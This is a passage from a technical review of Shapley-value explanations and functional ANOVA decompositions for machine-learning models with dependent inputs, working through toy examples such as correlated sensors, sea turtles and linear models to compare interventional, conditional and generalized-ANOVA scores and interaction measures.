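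However, inputs with a low correlation can still be strongly dependent. In another of Foote and Krizanc's tests, x₁ and x₂ are the sine and cosine of a random angle. Their correlation is zero, but every case lies on a circle, and shuffling either input moves cases off it. The forest's permutation scores for both inputs were again much higher than the conditional ones. The two kinds of importance are equal for the true formula here, so the difference in their definitions can't explain the gap.

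A nearly linear model also limits the harm, but adding a few terms can remove this protection. Borgonovo and colleagues predicted Boston house prices with a linear regression that included the products of all pairs of inputs. It explained about 92% of the variance in the test data, more than their neural network or random forest. But shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised its squared error by about 220, while always guessing the average price would give an error of about 84. The Shapley calculation for a house worth $8,800 included a predicted price of minus one million dollars.

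The random forest was much less affected on the same data because its predictions are averages of training outcomes, so they cannot fall outside the range of real prices. A forest can therefore be the worst of three models in one test and the safest in another.

In the remaining favourable case, the model continues smoothly into the empty region, as Borgonovo and colleagues' network did in the simulation. This helps only if the true relationship continues in the same way. The researchers could check this because they had written the formula, but with real data there are no outcomes in the empty region to check against.

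### Four models that agree on every real case

A small example proves that a model's behaviour on real cases does not determine its scores. Suppose two sensors, x₁ and x₂, report whether a machine is overheating, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. They have always agreed, with both reading 1 half the time and 0 the other half. Four possible alarm programs are "x₁", "x₂", "x₁ and x₂" and "x₁ or x₂". All of them return 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), so no test on past readings can distinguish them. The table gives their scores at (1, 1), using (0, 0) as the baseline.

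| Program | f(1, 0) | f(0, 1) | Baseline Shapley values | Baseline interaction score | Conditional Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | (1/4, 1/4) |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | (1/4, 1/4) |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 0 | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 | (1/4, 1/4) |
| x₁ or x₂ | 1 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | −1 | (1/4, 1/4) |

Now let the model return any number a at (1, 0) and any number b at (0, 1). The baseline scores are

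φ₁ = (1 + a − b)/2

φ₂ = (1 − a + b)/2

m({1, 2}) = 1 − a − b

The outputs on real cases fix only the sum φ₁ + φ₂ = 1. By choosing a and b, we can produce any split of that total together with any interaction score. If a = 10 and b = 0, the Shapley values are 5.5 and −4.5, and the interaction score is −9. Anyone who knows the scores can also calculate a and b, so apart from the total, the scores are only another way of writing two outputs that have never occurred in use. Interventional fills don't avoid the problem, since φ₁ becomes (1 + a − b)/4, which still depends on a and b.

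In a trained model, a and b can depend on chance. Gradient descent trains the linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ by repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the error. Because the inputs are always equal, both weights receive the same adjustment at every step, so the difference between them never changes. If they start at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3, which are also the baseline Shapley values. Swapping the starting weights swaps the scores. Linearity does not remove this dependence, because the data determine only the sum of the weights.

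Conditional scores avoid this arbitrariness because they average only over real cases. With both readings hidden, the expected output is 1/2. Revealing either one raises it to 1, and then revealing the other doesn't change it. Each input therefore scores 1/2 when revealed first and 0 when revealed second, for an average of 1/4, whichever program is running.

*Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that the root-mean-square difference between two models' conditional Shapley values cannot exceed the root-mean-square difference between their outputs on the data. Interventional scores have no such general limit.

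One of their constructions changes a model only on a rectangle that contains no data. Suppose a lender's model uses only income and debt, and 10% of applicants have debts above 500,000, but none of those applicants earns less than 20,000. Raising the model's output by 1 for incomes below 20,000 combined with debts above 500,000 changes no applicant's prediction. But it raises the interventional income score of every applicant who earns less than 20,000 by 0.05 and lowers their debt score by the same amount.

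The combinations do not have to be impossible. Miroshnikov and colleagues also consider linear models such as x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and 2x₁ + x₃, where x₁ and x₂ are the same quantity measured twice with small errors. If each error has a standard deviation of 0.01, the two models' outputs typically differ by about 0.014. But when both measurements are 1 and their averages are 0, the interventional score of x₂ is 1 in the first model and 0 in the second.

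The guarantee for conditional scores is also limited because it concerns an average over the data, so the scores of a few rare cases can still change a lot. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* argues that someone could manipulate even exact conditional scores by changing a model's behavior where data are scarce.

### Meaningless outputs or real differences

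Researchers interpret these disagreements in two ways. One group rejects scores that depend on outputs nobody will see. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, describe synthetic people who live in both Idaho and Los Angeles County, and patients whose minimum oxygen level is above their average. They conclude that users cannot trust an explanation of a decision if it relies on such cases. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) goes further and calls such explanations "often incorrect".

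*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* offers one sense in which they could be incorrect.

According to the 2023 paper, a model can match the true relationship on all real data and still have very different Shapley values, because the two differ on other inputs. This objection holds for Hooker and colleagues' simulation, where the true formula gives a value for every input, but not for the two sensors. Past data contain no correct output for sensor readings that disagree, so neither (1, 0) nor (1/2, 1/2) is the true score. Because nothing constrains a model's output for combinations absent from the data, a developer can still exploit those combinations to hide the model's use of race.

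The other reading, which fits Chen and colleagues' phrase "true to the model", is that the scores show real differences between programs. The four alarm programs behave differently when the sensors disagree. If the second sensor fails and returns 0 while the machine overheats, the programs "x₁" and "x₁ or x₂" still sound the alarm, but "x₂" and "x₁ and x₂" do not. The conditional scores are the same for all four programs, so they don't show this difference.

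The baseline Shapley values only partly show what happens when a sensor fails. They are the same for "x₁ and x₂", which misses the overheating if either sensor fails, and for "x₁ or x₂", which still detects it if only one fails. The interaction score distinguishes the two programs, since it is 1 for the first and −1 for the second.

The choice between the interpretations should depend on whether the unseen combinations could occur. Sensors often fail, so the outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1) matter to whoever runs the machine. But no patient's minimum oxygen level can exceed their average, so a score that depends on the model's output for such a patient can matter only if someone enters the data wrongly. The values that replace masked inputs also have to resemble the expected change. A baseline of 0 correctly represents a sensor that fails by returning 0, but not one that starts returning random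 values.

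## What uncertainty quantification learned about dependent inputs

Statisticians and engineers were studying dependent inputs well before SHAP appeared in 2017. Engineers who simulate systems such as rivers and gas networks on computers often know the inputs only roughly. They therefore give the inputs a probability distribution, run the simulation for many random draws and see how much the output varies. This field is called uncertainty quantification. In one branch, global sensitivity analysis, researchers measure how much of the output's variance is due to each uncertain input.

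Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, list the practical reasons for wanting such a measure. Engineers want to know which input they should measure more precisely to make the output less uncertain, and which inputs they can fix at some value without losing information. The mathematics is close to that of masking, since both involve predicting the output of a function f when only some inputs are known.

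### The functional ANOVA

In 1948, Wassily Hoeffding showed that when the inputs are independent, a function with finite variance can be split into separate effects in exactly one way:

f(x) = Σ f_S(x_S), summed over all sets S of inputs

The term for the empty set is a constant, the average output. The other terms are one-input effects and joint effects of ever larger groups. This is the functional ANOVA, where ANOVA stands for analysis of variance. Each effect has an explicit formula:

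f_S(x_S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) E[f(X) | X_T = x_T], summed over all subsets T of S

This is again the Möbius transform, applied to the conditional value function. So when the inputs are independent, a group's interaction score is its functional ANOVA effect for the case being explained.

The effects are also orthogonal, meaning any two are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of f. Dividing each variance by the total gives the Sobol' indices, the shares of the output's variance that come from each input and each group of inputs.

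Suppose that the two sensors in the alarm program "x₁ and x₂" are instead independent and that each reads 1 half the time. The average output is 1/4. Each one-input effect is +1/4 when the sensor reads 1 and −1/4 when it reads 0. The joint effect is +1/4 when the sensors agree and −1/4 when they differ. These four terms add up to the program's output, which is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three points. Each of the three effects has a variance of 1/16, and these variances add up to the output's variance of 3/16, so each Sobol' index is 1/3.

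Researchers usually report two numbers for each input. The first-order index, here 1/3, is the share of the variance due to the input's one-input effect. The total index, here 2/3, adds to this the shares of all joint effects that involve the input.

Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026) point out in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* that masking can produce functional ANOVA effects even when the real inputs are dependent, if the averages use a distribution in which the inputs are independent, for example by drawing each hidden value from a different file. The interaction scores are then the effects of f in an imaginary population where each input has its usual distribution but is independent of the others. That population includes, as ordinary members, the impossible combinations that worry critics of interventional scores.

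### What dependence breaks

Now let the model be f = x₁ + x₂, where the inputs are the standard normal pair with a correlation of 0.9. The variance of the output is

1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8

The last term comes from the covariance of the two inputs. It makes up almost half of the total, and it belongs to neither input alone.

Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, show what happens when one applies the independent-input formula to such a model. In this case it gives one-input effects of 1.9x₁ and 1.9x₂ and a joint effect of −0.9(x₁ + x₂). The three still add up to f, but they are correlated, and their variances sum to about 10.3 instead of 3.8. The formula also produces a joint effect for a model that only adds its inputs.

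The Sobol' indices can no longer be read as shares of the output's variance. Each input alone explains 95% of the variance, so both first-order indices are 0.95, and the pair's index must be −0.90 for the indices to sum to 1. Each input's total index is supposed to include its first-order effect, but it is only 0.05 because the other input leaves only 5% of the variance unexplained.

Iooss and Prieur review several early attempts to deal with this. One was to treat a set of correlated inputs as a single input. This is sound, but it doesn't show how much each input in the set contributes. Other researchers transformed the inputs into independent ones. They kept the first input unchanged and reduced each later input to the part that the earlier ones do not predict. The result then depends on the order of the inputs. When f = x₁, for example, x₁ gets all the variance if it comes first, but only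 19% if x₂ comes first, with the other 81% going to x₂.

### The generalized functional ANOVA

Another approach was to ask for less orthogonality. In 1994, Charles Stone used a decomposition in which each joint effect is uncorrelated with every function of fewer of its own inputs:

E[f_S(X_S) g(X_T)] = 0 for every function g and every set T strictly inside S

Statisticians call this hierarchical orthogonality. The effect of the pair {1, 2} must be uncorrelated with anything computed from x₁ alone or from x₂ alone, but the effects of x₁ and x₂ may be correlated with each other. Giles Hooker, who later co-wrote the permutation study described above, turned the idea into an optimization problem in 2007 and named it the generalized functional ANOVA.

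For f = x₁ + x₂, the generalized effects are x₁ and x₂, with no joint effect. For f = x₁, the only effect is x₁.

We can calculate the joint effect for the program "x₁ and x₂" if the sensors agree in 90% of cases. Both read 1 in 45% of cases, both read 0 in 45%, and each kind of disagreement occurs in 5%. The joint effect must average zero separately over the cases with x₁ = 1 and those with x₁ = 0, and likewise for x₂. Only multiples of one function meet all four conditions. That function is 1/p(x) when the sensors agree and −1/p(x) when they differ, where p(x) is the probability of the case. Matching the program's four outputs then gives the following effects.

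| Case | Probability | Constant | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ | Joint effect | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.45 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.45 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |

The joint effect accounts for 9% of the variance, compared with 33% when the sensors were independent. The program hasn't changed, but the cases in which its interaction shows up have become rarer.

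Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, proved that the decomposition exists and is unique under a condition on the probability density p. For some constant M above zero, and for every way of dividing the inputs into two blocks S and H,

p(x) ≥ M · p(x_S) · p(x_H)

The condition requires every combination to be at least M times as probable as it would be if the two blocks were independent. The sensors meet it with M = 0.2, since each disagreement has a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.25.

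Chastaing and colleagues also defined an importance index for each effect:

[Var(f_S) + the covariances of f_S with the other effects] / Var(f)

These indices always sum to 1, because the covariances are now part of the shares.

### Shapley effects

One conceptual problem Owen and Prieur see with this approach is that its density condition rules out many common distributions. The condition fails for normally distributed inputs with any correlation, because the ratio of the joint density to the product of the separate densities falls towards zero far from the centre. It also fails whenever some combination of individually possible values cannot occur.

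The other problem is that an index can be negative. For f = 2x₁ − x₂ with the same correlated pair, the effects 2x₁ and −x₂ have variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of −1.8. The output has a variance of 1.4, so the index of x₁ is (4 − 1.8)/1.4 = 1.57 and that of x₂ is (1 − 1.8)/1.4 = −0.57. An input the model never uses would have an index of zero and so rank above x₂.

The negative index reflects how −x₂ cancels part of the variation from 2x₁. Without that term, the output's variance would rise from 1.4 to 4. But the index is a poor measure of importance, because it is negative even though x₂ clearly matters.

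Owen and Prieur prefer a measure that Song, Nelson and Staum had recommended for dependent inputs earlier in 2016. It uses a value function that describes the whole population instead of a single case:

v(S) = Var(E[f(X) | X_S]) / Var(f(X))

This is the share of the output's variance predictable from the inputs in S. The Shapley values of v are called Shapley effects. They sum to 1, and they cannot be negative because learning another input never makes the best prediction worse. Gnasso's conditional importance, described earlier, is the same quantity before division by Var(f).

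When the inputs are independent, Shapley effects split each Sobol' index equally among the inputs in its group, so each sensor in the independent alarm example gets 1/3 plus half of 1/3, or 1/2. When there are only two inputs, independent or not, each input's Shapley effect is the average of its first-order and total indices.

Shapley effects are also defined when some combinations of inputs are impossible. Owen and Prieur's example is the weight of a sea turtle, with inputs for whether it carries eggs and whether it is male. Suppose that 20% of the turtles are females with eggs, which weigh 110 kg, 30% are females without eggs, at 100 kg, and 50% are males, at 90 kg. With these invented numbers, sex gets a Shapley effect of 0.56 and eggs 0.44. The calculation never needs the weight of a male with eggs. Owen and Prieur concede that comparing two such inputs may seem unreasonable, but the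 Shapley value still allows the comparison.

### Credit for an unused input, again

For f = x₁ and the correlated pair, x₁ alone explains all of the variance and x₂ alone explains 0.9² = 81% of it. x₂ therefore contributes 0.81 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives Shapley effects of 0.405 for x₂ and 0.595 for x₁. For a correlation of ρ, Owen and Prieur report effects of ρ²/2 and 1 − ρ²/2, and they don't treat this result as a flaw.

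Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, object that an input can have a large Shapley effect even if the model does not use it. They note that researchers have nicknamed this problem "Shapley's joke". Iooss and Prieur had suggested using Shapley effects to find inputs that engineers can safely hold constant, and an effect near zero does identify such an input. But Shapley effects lack what statisticians already called the exclusion property in regression, which says that an input whose coefficient is zero should have zero importance.

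Herin and colleagues start from the variance that remains unexplained when a set of inputs is unknown:

w(S) = 1 − v(all inputs outside S)

For a single input, w is its total Sobol' index. The proportional marginal effects of two inputs divide the variance in proportion to w({1}) and w({2}). With more inputs, the method averages over the orders in which inputs can be revealed, as the Shapley value does, but gives some orders more weight. An input that the model ignores has w = 0, because it adds nothing once the others are known. Herin and colleagues prove that the proportional marginal effect of such an input is zero, however strongly it is correlated with the others.

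The measures differ widely for the two small models with a correlation of 0.9.

| Measure | f = x₁: x₁ | f = x₁: x₂ | f = 2x₁ − x₂: x₁ | f = 2x₁ − x₂: x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol' index | 1 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Total Sobol' index | 0.19 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Generalized ANOVA index | 1 | 0 | 1.57 | −0.57 |
| Shapley effect | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Proportional marginal effect | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

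Which row is useful depends on the task. An engineer who wants to simplify the program f = x₁ can delete x₂, as its proportional marginal effect of zero correctly indicates. But if x₁ is hard to measure, x₂ is useful because learning it would remove 81% of the uncertainty about the output, and the zero does not reflect that. Some researchers report both kinds of measure. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) applies both to estimates of the radiation dose that organs receive in CT scans.

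### When the decomposition is unique

Owen and Prieur's objection about restrictive conditions applies much less now than it did in 2016. In *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023), Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues proved that the generalized functional ANOVA exists and is unique under two weaker conditions. No group of inputs can completely determine another, and there is a limit on how strongly different groups can depend on each other.

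With two inputs, the conditions require only that the maximal correlation be below 1. The maximal correlation is the highest correlation that any function of x₁ can have with any function of x₂. For a normal pair, it equals the absolute value of the ordinary correlation. Our pair has a maximal correlation of 0.9, so it meets this requirement, although it fails the older density condition.

The decomposition can also be unique when some combinations of inputs are impossible. The maximal correlation of the two turtle inputs is 0.5, so their decomposition is unique, with a constant of 97 kg, +8 for eggs or −2 for no eggs, and +5 for females or −5 for males. There is no joint effect, because the only case that could reveal one, a male with eggs, never occurs. The weight a model returns for such an animal doesn't affect the result.

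The same is true of some continuous inputs. Owen and Prieur's example of a troublesome region is a triangle where x₁ cannot exceed x₂, just as a birth date cannot come after a graduation date. If the cases are spread evenly over the triangle, the maximal correlation is again 0.5.

The conditions fail for two sensors that always agree, and also for the sine and cosine of a random angle, the pair in Foote and Krizanc's test. The squared sine is exactly 1 minus the squared cosine, so the maximal correlation between the two inputs is 1. One can therefore move any multiple of the squared sine into the cosine's effect without changing f on any real case.

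Il Idrissi and colleagues also propose reporting two numbers for each effect instead of one index. The structural contribution is the effect's own variance, and the correlative contribution is the sum of its covariances with other effects. For x₂ in f = 2x₁ − x₂, these are 1 and −1.8. Reporting them separately avoids a confusing negative share and shows that the negative part comes from covariance.

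They also prove that the conditional averages in Hoeffding's formula give the generalized effects if and only if the inputs are independent. When inputs depend on each other, the interaction scores from conditional fills are therefore not generalized ANOVA effects, even with exact conditional distributions.

### The explicit solutions of 2026

Il Idrissi and colleagues gave explicit formulas only for two binary inputs and left open how to estimate larger models. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, March 2026) gives a solution for any number of categorical inputs, meaning inputs with a limited set of values, such as colour or blood type. It extends the calculation for the two sensors. Each effect is a weighted sum of simple functions, with weights given by a system of linear equations. The value of each function is +1, −1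 or 0, divided by the probability of the group's values. There is exactly one solution if every combination of values can occur.

When some combinations of inputs cannot occur, there are more functions than the data can distinguish. Ferrere and colleagues go through the functions in a fixed order, starting with those of single inputs, and keep only those that add something new. One dataset describes 8,124 mushrooms by 22 inputs, which allow about 10¹⁴ combinations. For this dataset, 86 functions of single inputs reproduced a classifier's outputs almost perfectly, and the computation took 0.3 seconds. For a model that classifies poker hands, single-input effects explained only 0.3% of the variance, as expected, since a card's value depends on the others.

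The order in which the inputs are listed can determine which input gets credit. In one test by Ferrere and colleagues, x₃ is always equal to x₂, and the model returns the sign of x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃. The model reads x₃, but the procedure assigns it no effect because x₂ comes earlier in the list. If x₃ had come first, x₂ would have been assigned no effect. Ferrere and colleagues describe this kind of choice as arbitrary and attribute it to the data, not to their method. They are correct, but an auditor who sees a zero for x₃ could easily conclude that the model does not use it.

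The theory for impossible combinations also contains an error. Ferrere and colleagues state that their effects always satisfy hierarchical orthogonality, which requires the function for a pair of inputs to average zero. In their own example with the three cases (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), it averages 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. This does not affect their result there, because the constant and the one-input functions already reproduce every output and the procedure leaves out the pair's function. With larger groups, the solution could include a joint function that is not orthogonal to the functions for smaller groups. A proper decomposition still exists for any finite set of cases, but these functions do not always produce it.

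In May 2026, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* by Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues gave the solution for continuous inputs, replacing the +1 and −1 with polynomials and the probabilities with densities. They prove that the resulting functions give every f a unique and stable decomposition. On six real datasets, one-input and two-input effects reproduced at least 85% of the variance in the models' outputs.

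They also tested whether an unused input, x₃, would get an effect close to zero, and it did for their method and several others. But their distribution keeps the correlation between any two inputs below 1/3, so the test does not show how the estimates behave when inputs depend strongly on each other.

### The assumption of a full rectangle

The continuous result assumes that the data's density stays above some positive constant for every combination of values within the inputs' ranges. With two inputs, the data must fill the whole rectangle. This assumption excludes the birth and graduation dates, the triangle and every other case with an impossible combination.

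The assumption is standard, as Ferrere and colleagues say. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) also make it in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, and call it mild. They explain image classifiers through scores for concepts such as "beak" or "legs". If a list contained both "beak" and "feathers", the assumption would require images with the highest beak score and the lowest feather score, and the same for every other combination of concepts. The assumption is therefore not mild for a long list of related concepts. The categorical paper by Ferrere and colleagues is more realistic because it allows for datasets in which a large proportion of combinations are structurally impossible.

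A distribution can also satisfy the assumption while leaving parts of the input space with practically no data. Suppose we take the normal pair with a correlation of 0.9 and restrict both variables to the range from −2 to 2. The density is positive on the whole square, so the theorem applies, but practically no data fall near the corner (2, −2). The constant M in Chastaing and colleagues' condition would be about 10⁻¹⁵, which makes their stability guarantee almost worthless.

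So a full rectangle is neither necessary for a unique decomposition nor enough to make one easy to estimate. The maximal correlation is a better guide for two inputs, but it is hard to check in practice. With many inputs, the conditions of Il Idrissi and colleagues involve every pair of groups. The categorical formulas can handle data with gaps, but they require an arbitrary choice when the gaps allow several decompositions. They also treat combinations missing from the sample as impossible, although many may only be rare.

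### What rare combinations decide

The generalized functional ANOVA is useful for masking because it uses only outputs for cases that can occur and still gives no credit to an unused input. Interventional scores can depend on outputs for impossible cases, while conditional scores can give credit to unused inputs. Ferrere and colleagues therefore use the ANOVA effects to define a new value function, in which v(S) is the sum of the effects of all groups of inputs within S.

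However, this value function does not remove the dependence on extrapolation. Let the two sensors disagree with probability 2q, equally often in each direction. As before, the program returns a at (1, 0) and b at (0, 1). The generalized effects at (1, 1) are then

f₁ = (1 + a − b)/4

f₂ = (1 − a + b)/4

f₁₂ = q(1 − a − b)

The one-input effects do not depend on q. If the sensors disagree once in a million readings and the program returns 10 at (1, 0) and 0 at (0, 1), the effects are 2.75 and −2.25, the same as if disagreements were common. They also equal the interventional Shapley values we found for sensors that never disagree. The values a and b drop out only when q is exactly zero, and the decomposition is then no longer unique.

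Proportional marginal effects also divide the variance between the sensors in a fixed ratio, a² + (1 − b)² to b² + (1 − a)², regardless of q. The Shapley effects, by contrast, both approach 1/2 as disagreements become rarer.

No measure can always give unused inputs a score of zero and also give almost identical scores to programs with almost identical outputs. The programs "x₁" and "x₂" give the same output in all but one reading in a million. The first requirement gives all the credit to x₁ in one program and to x₂ in the other, which violates the second. An analyst who insists on zero for unused inputs therefore has to rely on the model's outputs for the rarest combinations of inputs. A million past readings would contain only about one in which x₁ and x₂ differ, so there would be little data to check those outputs against.

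## How masking creates, hides and reverses interactions

An interaction score is supposed to show that a model combines certain inputs, as the review model combines "never" and "fails". The score is calculated from the model's outputs on masked inputs, so it also depends on what replaces the hidden inputs. The choice of replacement can create an interaction in a model that only adds, hide one in a model that only multiplies, or turn a positive interaction negative.

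### An interaction in a model that ignores one input

Take the earlier example of f = x₁ at the point (1, 1), with standard normal inputs that have a correlation of 0.9. With conditional fills, revealing x₁ alone raises the expected output from 0 to 1, and revealing x₂ alone raises it to 0.9. Their interaction score is

m({1, 2}) = 1 − 1 − 0.9 + 0 = −0.9

Fumagalli and colleagues derive the conditional effects for any linear model of two normal inputs. For f = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ and standard normal inputs with correlation ρ, their formulas reduce to:

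- effect of x₁: (β₁ + ρβ₂)x₁
- effect of x₂: (β₂ + ρβ₁)x₂
- interaction: −ρ(β₂x₁ + β₁x₂)

Each input's single effect includes what that input reveals about the other, and the interaction removes the double counting. Researchers often call a negative interaction a redundancy, and x₁ and x₂ are redundant as information about the output, but the program has no step that combines them. The interaction is zero for every linear model with a baseline, with interventional fills or in the generalized functional ANOVA.

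### Four interaction scores for one product

Now let the model be f = x₁x₂, which returns 2 at the point (2, 1). This point is unusual but plausible, since X₂ is 1 or lower in about 3% of cases where X₁ = 2.

With a baseline of zero, hiding either input makes the product zero. Only the full input gives 2, so the interaction is 2.

With interventional fills, the average output is 0.9 when both inputs are hidden, because the average product of the two inputs equals their correlation. If only x₁ = 2 is visible, the average output is 2 times the mean of X₂, which is 0. It is also 0 if only x₂ is visible. Revealing either input alone therefore has an effect of −0.9, and the interaction is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0.9 = 2.9.

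With conditional fills, X₂ averages 1.8 given x₁ = 2, so the output averages 3.6. Given x₂ = 1, the output averages 0.9. The interaction is 2 − 3.6 − 0.9 + 0.9 = −1.6.

The generalized functional ANOVA needs a joint effect that averages zero for every fixed value of x₁, and likewise for x₂. For this pair it has the form

f₁₂ = x₁x₂ − 0.9 − a(x₁² − 1) − a(x₂² − 1)

where a(x₁² − 1) and a(x₂² − 1) are the single effects. For a fixed x₁, the average of x₁X₂ is 0.9x₁², and the average of X₂² − 1 is 0.81(x₁² − 1). The joint effect then averages (0.9 − a − 0.81a)(x₁² − 1), which is zero for every x₁ only if a = 0.9/1.81, or about 0.497. At (2, 1), the interaction is 2 − 0.9 − 1.49 − 0 = −0.39.

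| | Baseline (zero) | Interventional | Conditional | Generalized ANOVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Effect of x₁ | 0 | −0.9 | 2.7 | 1.49 |
| Effect of x₂ | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 2 | 2.9 | −1.6 | −0.39 |
| **Sum** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The sign changes because the interaction is the actual output minus the total of the other three rows. With a zero baseline that total is 0 and the output is 2, so the interaction is positive. With conditional fills the total is 3.6, so the interaction is negative. An observer who sees x₁ = 2 expects x₂ to be about 1.8, but x₂ is only 1, so the product is lower than expected. The generalized ANOVA fits the single effects together and avoids the double counting, but its total of 2.39 is still above 2, so the interaction is still negative.

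None of this involves extrapolation error, since the model multiplies its inputs correctly everywhere. The four scores differ only because they have different estimands.

The correlation can also hide the interaction. At (2, 1), the conditional score is 2 − 4ρ, so it is zero when the correlation ρ is 0.5, even though the model only multiplies its inputs. The generalized score reaches zero at a correlation of about 0.64.

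### Moving the baseline

With a baseline (b₁, b₂), Fumagalli and colleagues' formula for the product is

m({1, 2}) = (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂)

At (2, 1), the interaction is 6 with a baseline of (−1, −1) and −0.25 with a baseline of (1.5, 1.5). Averaging the formula over baselines drawn from the data gives the interventional score of 2.9.

With the baseline (1.5, 1.5), the calculation uses only the points (2, 1), (2, 1.5), (1.5, 1) and (1.5, 1.5), all of which are realistic for this pair. Keeping masked inputs inside the training distribution therefore does not determine even the sign of an interaction, so the analyst still has to specify the baseline.

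If b₁ = 2, masking x₁ changes nothing and the interaction disappears. The same happens whenever an input already equals its baseline. For example, if the baseline for missed payments in a loan application is zero and the applicant has missed none, that field always scores zero, alone or in a group, even if the clean record decided the outcome.

### What a pure interaction can mean

Whether f = x₁ has a pure interaction depends on the definition of "pure". Fumagalli and colleagues describe m(S) as the pure contribution of a group, and by that definition f = x₁ has a pure interaction of −0.9 under conditional fills. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) define a pure interaction as variation in the outcome that no smaller set of inputs can explain. This is the generalized ANOVA effect, and by this definition f = x₁ has no pure interaction.

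Lengerich and colleagues studied models that analysts read directly, as a sum of single-input and two-input tables. Different sets of tables can add up to the same function. For two yes/no inputs, "x₁ or x₂" equals x₁ + x₂ minus "x₁ and x₂", so one analyst could report an OR interaction with no single effects, while another could report two positive single effects with a negative AND interaction. Similarly, x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ equals (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, which has no single-input terms.

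Their algorithm turns any of these descriptions into one standard form without changing the model's predictions. It subtracts each row's average (weighted by how common each cell is) from that row of the joint table and adds it to the matching single effect. Then it does the same with the columns and repeats until every average is zero. Lengerich and colleagues give a bound by which the amount left to move halves at every step, but this is too optimistic for strongly dependent inputs. For two sensors that agree in 90% of cases, the amount left falls by only a fifth per step after the first.

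In a model of Californian house prices, the joint table for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, because there were no houses there to constrain it. Purification removed this error and showed that the high values came from the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas. Lengerich and colleagues also trained models to imitate COMPAS, a system that predicts reoffending and guides bail decisions. Many effects of single features had the opposite sign when read directly from boosted trees rather than from purified models. The strength of the purified effects still depended on the distribution used for the weights.

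That dependence is unavoidable because a pure interaction is defined relative to a population. Lengerich and colleagues consider the true data distribution the correct one for interpreting a model, but acknowledge that it is rarely known. The right reference also depends on the question. The −0.39 in the product example compares one case with the best additive summary of all cases. Someone who wants to know what changes when both entries go from 0 to their current values needs the baseline score of 2.

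Whether two inputs interact also depends on the scale of the output. Lengerich and colleagues point out that, for positive inputs, x₁x₂ contains an interaction but its logarithm, log x₁ + log x₂, does not. Two words can therefore interact in a language model's probabilities but not in its log probabilities.

### Learning what absence looks like

Since the choice of baseline affects the measured interactions so much, one could try to find the correct baseline. *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes learning it from the model. The paper assumes that the correct baseline explains the outputs with the fewest nonzero interaction scores, because a wrong baseline breaks up one real pattern into many false ones.

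One example is the function w(x_p − 2)(x_q − 3) at x_p = 3 and x_q = 4, where it returns w. With the baseline (2, 3), the only nonzero score is an interaction of w, and each input has a Shapley value of 0.5w. With the baseline (1, 1), the constant is 2w, the single effects of x_p and x_q are −4w and −3w, and the interaction is 6w. The Shapley values become −w for x_p and 0 for x_q. In a single product of many inputs, each additional wrong baseline value can double the number of patterns with nonzero scores.

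Counting all patterns takes too long for large inputs, so Ren and colleagues adjust the baseline to shrink the effects of small groups. In a test on 100 random formulas with inputs of 0 or 1, about 98% of the learned baseline values were closer to the correct value than to the wrong one. On another set of formulas, all the resulting Shapley values were correct, compared with 83% for a zero baseline and 66% for conditional fills.

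These tests show that the method finds the baseline that makes a formula simplest. They don't show that this baseline represents absence. The alarm program "x₁ or x₂" can be written as 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), which contains a single product, so its correct baseline by this rule is 1. Two sensors reporting that the machine is overheating would then count as "no information". When both do report it, masking changes nothing, so both sensors score zero even though the alarm sounds. For "x₁ and x₂", the rule selects a baseline of 0, although this program gives the same output as "x₁ or x₂" whenever the sensors agree.

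The rule also has a trivial solution, because every effect except the constant disappears if the baseline equals the input being explained. Using one baseline for many examples prevents this, but Ren and colleagues also allow a separate baseline for each example.

On 20 real images from each of two datasets, Ren and colleagues' baselines left fewer effects in partly masked images than zero, average, blurred or conditional fills did. This is a weak test, since they trained the baselines to reduce such effects. They also argue that a baseline that looks out-of-distribution need not produce abnormal features in a network. This is true, but a small number of effects does not show that the network's response to the baseline is meaningful.

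### AND–OR interactions in language models

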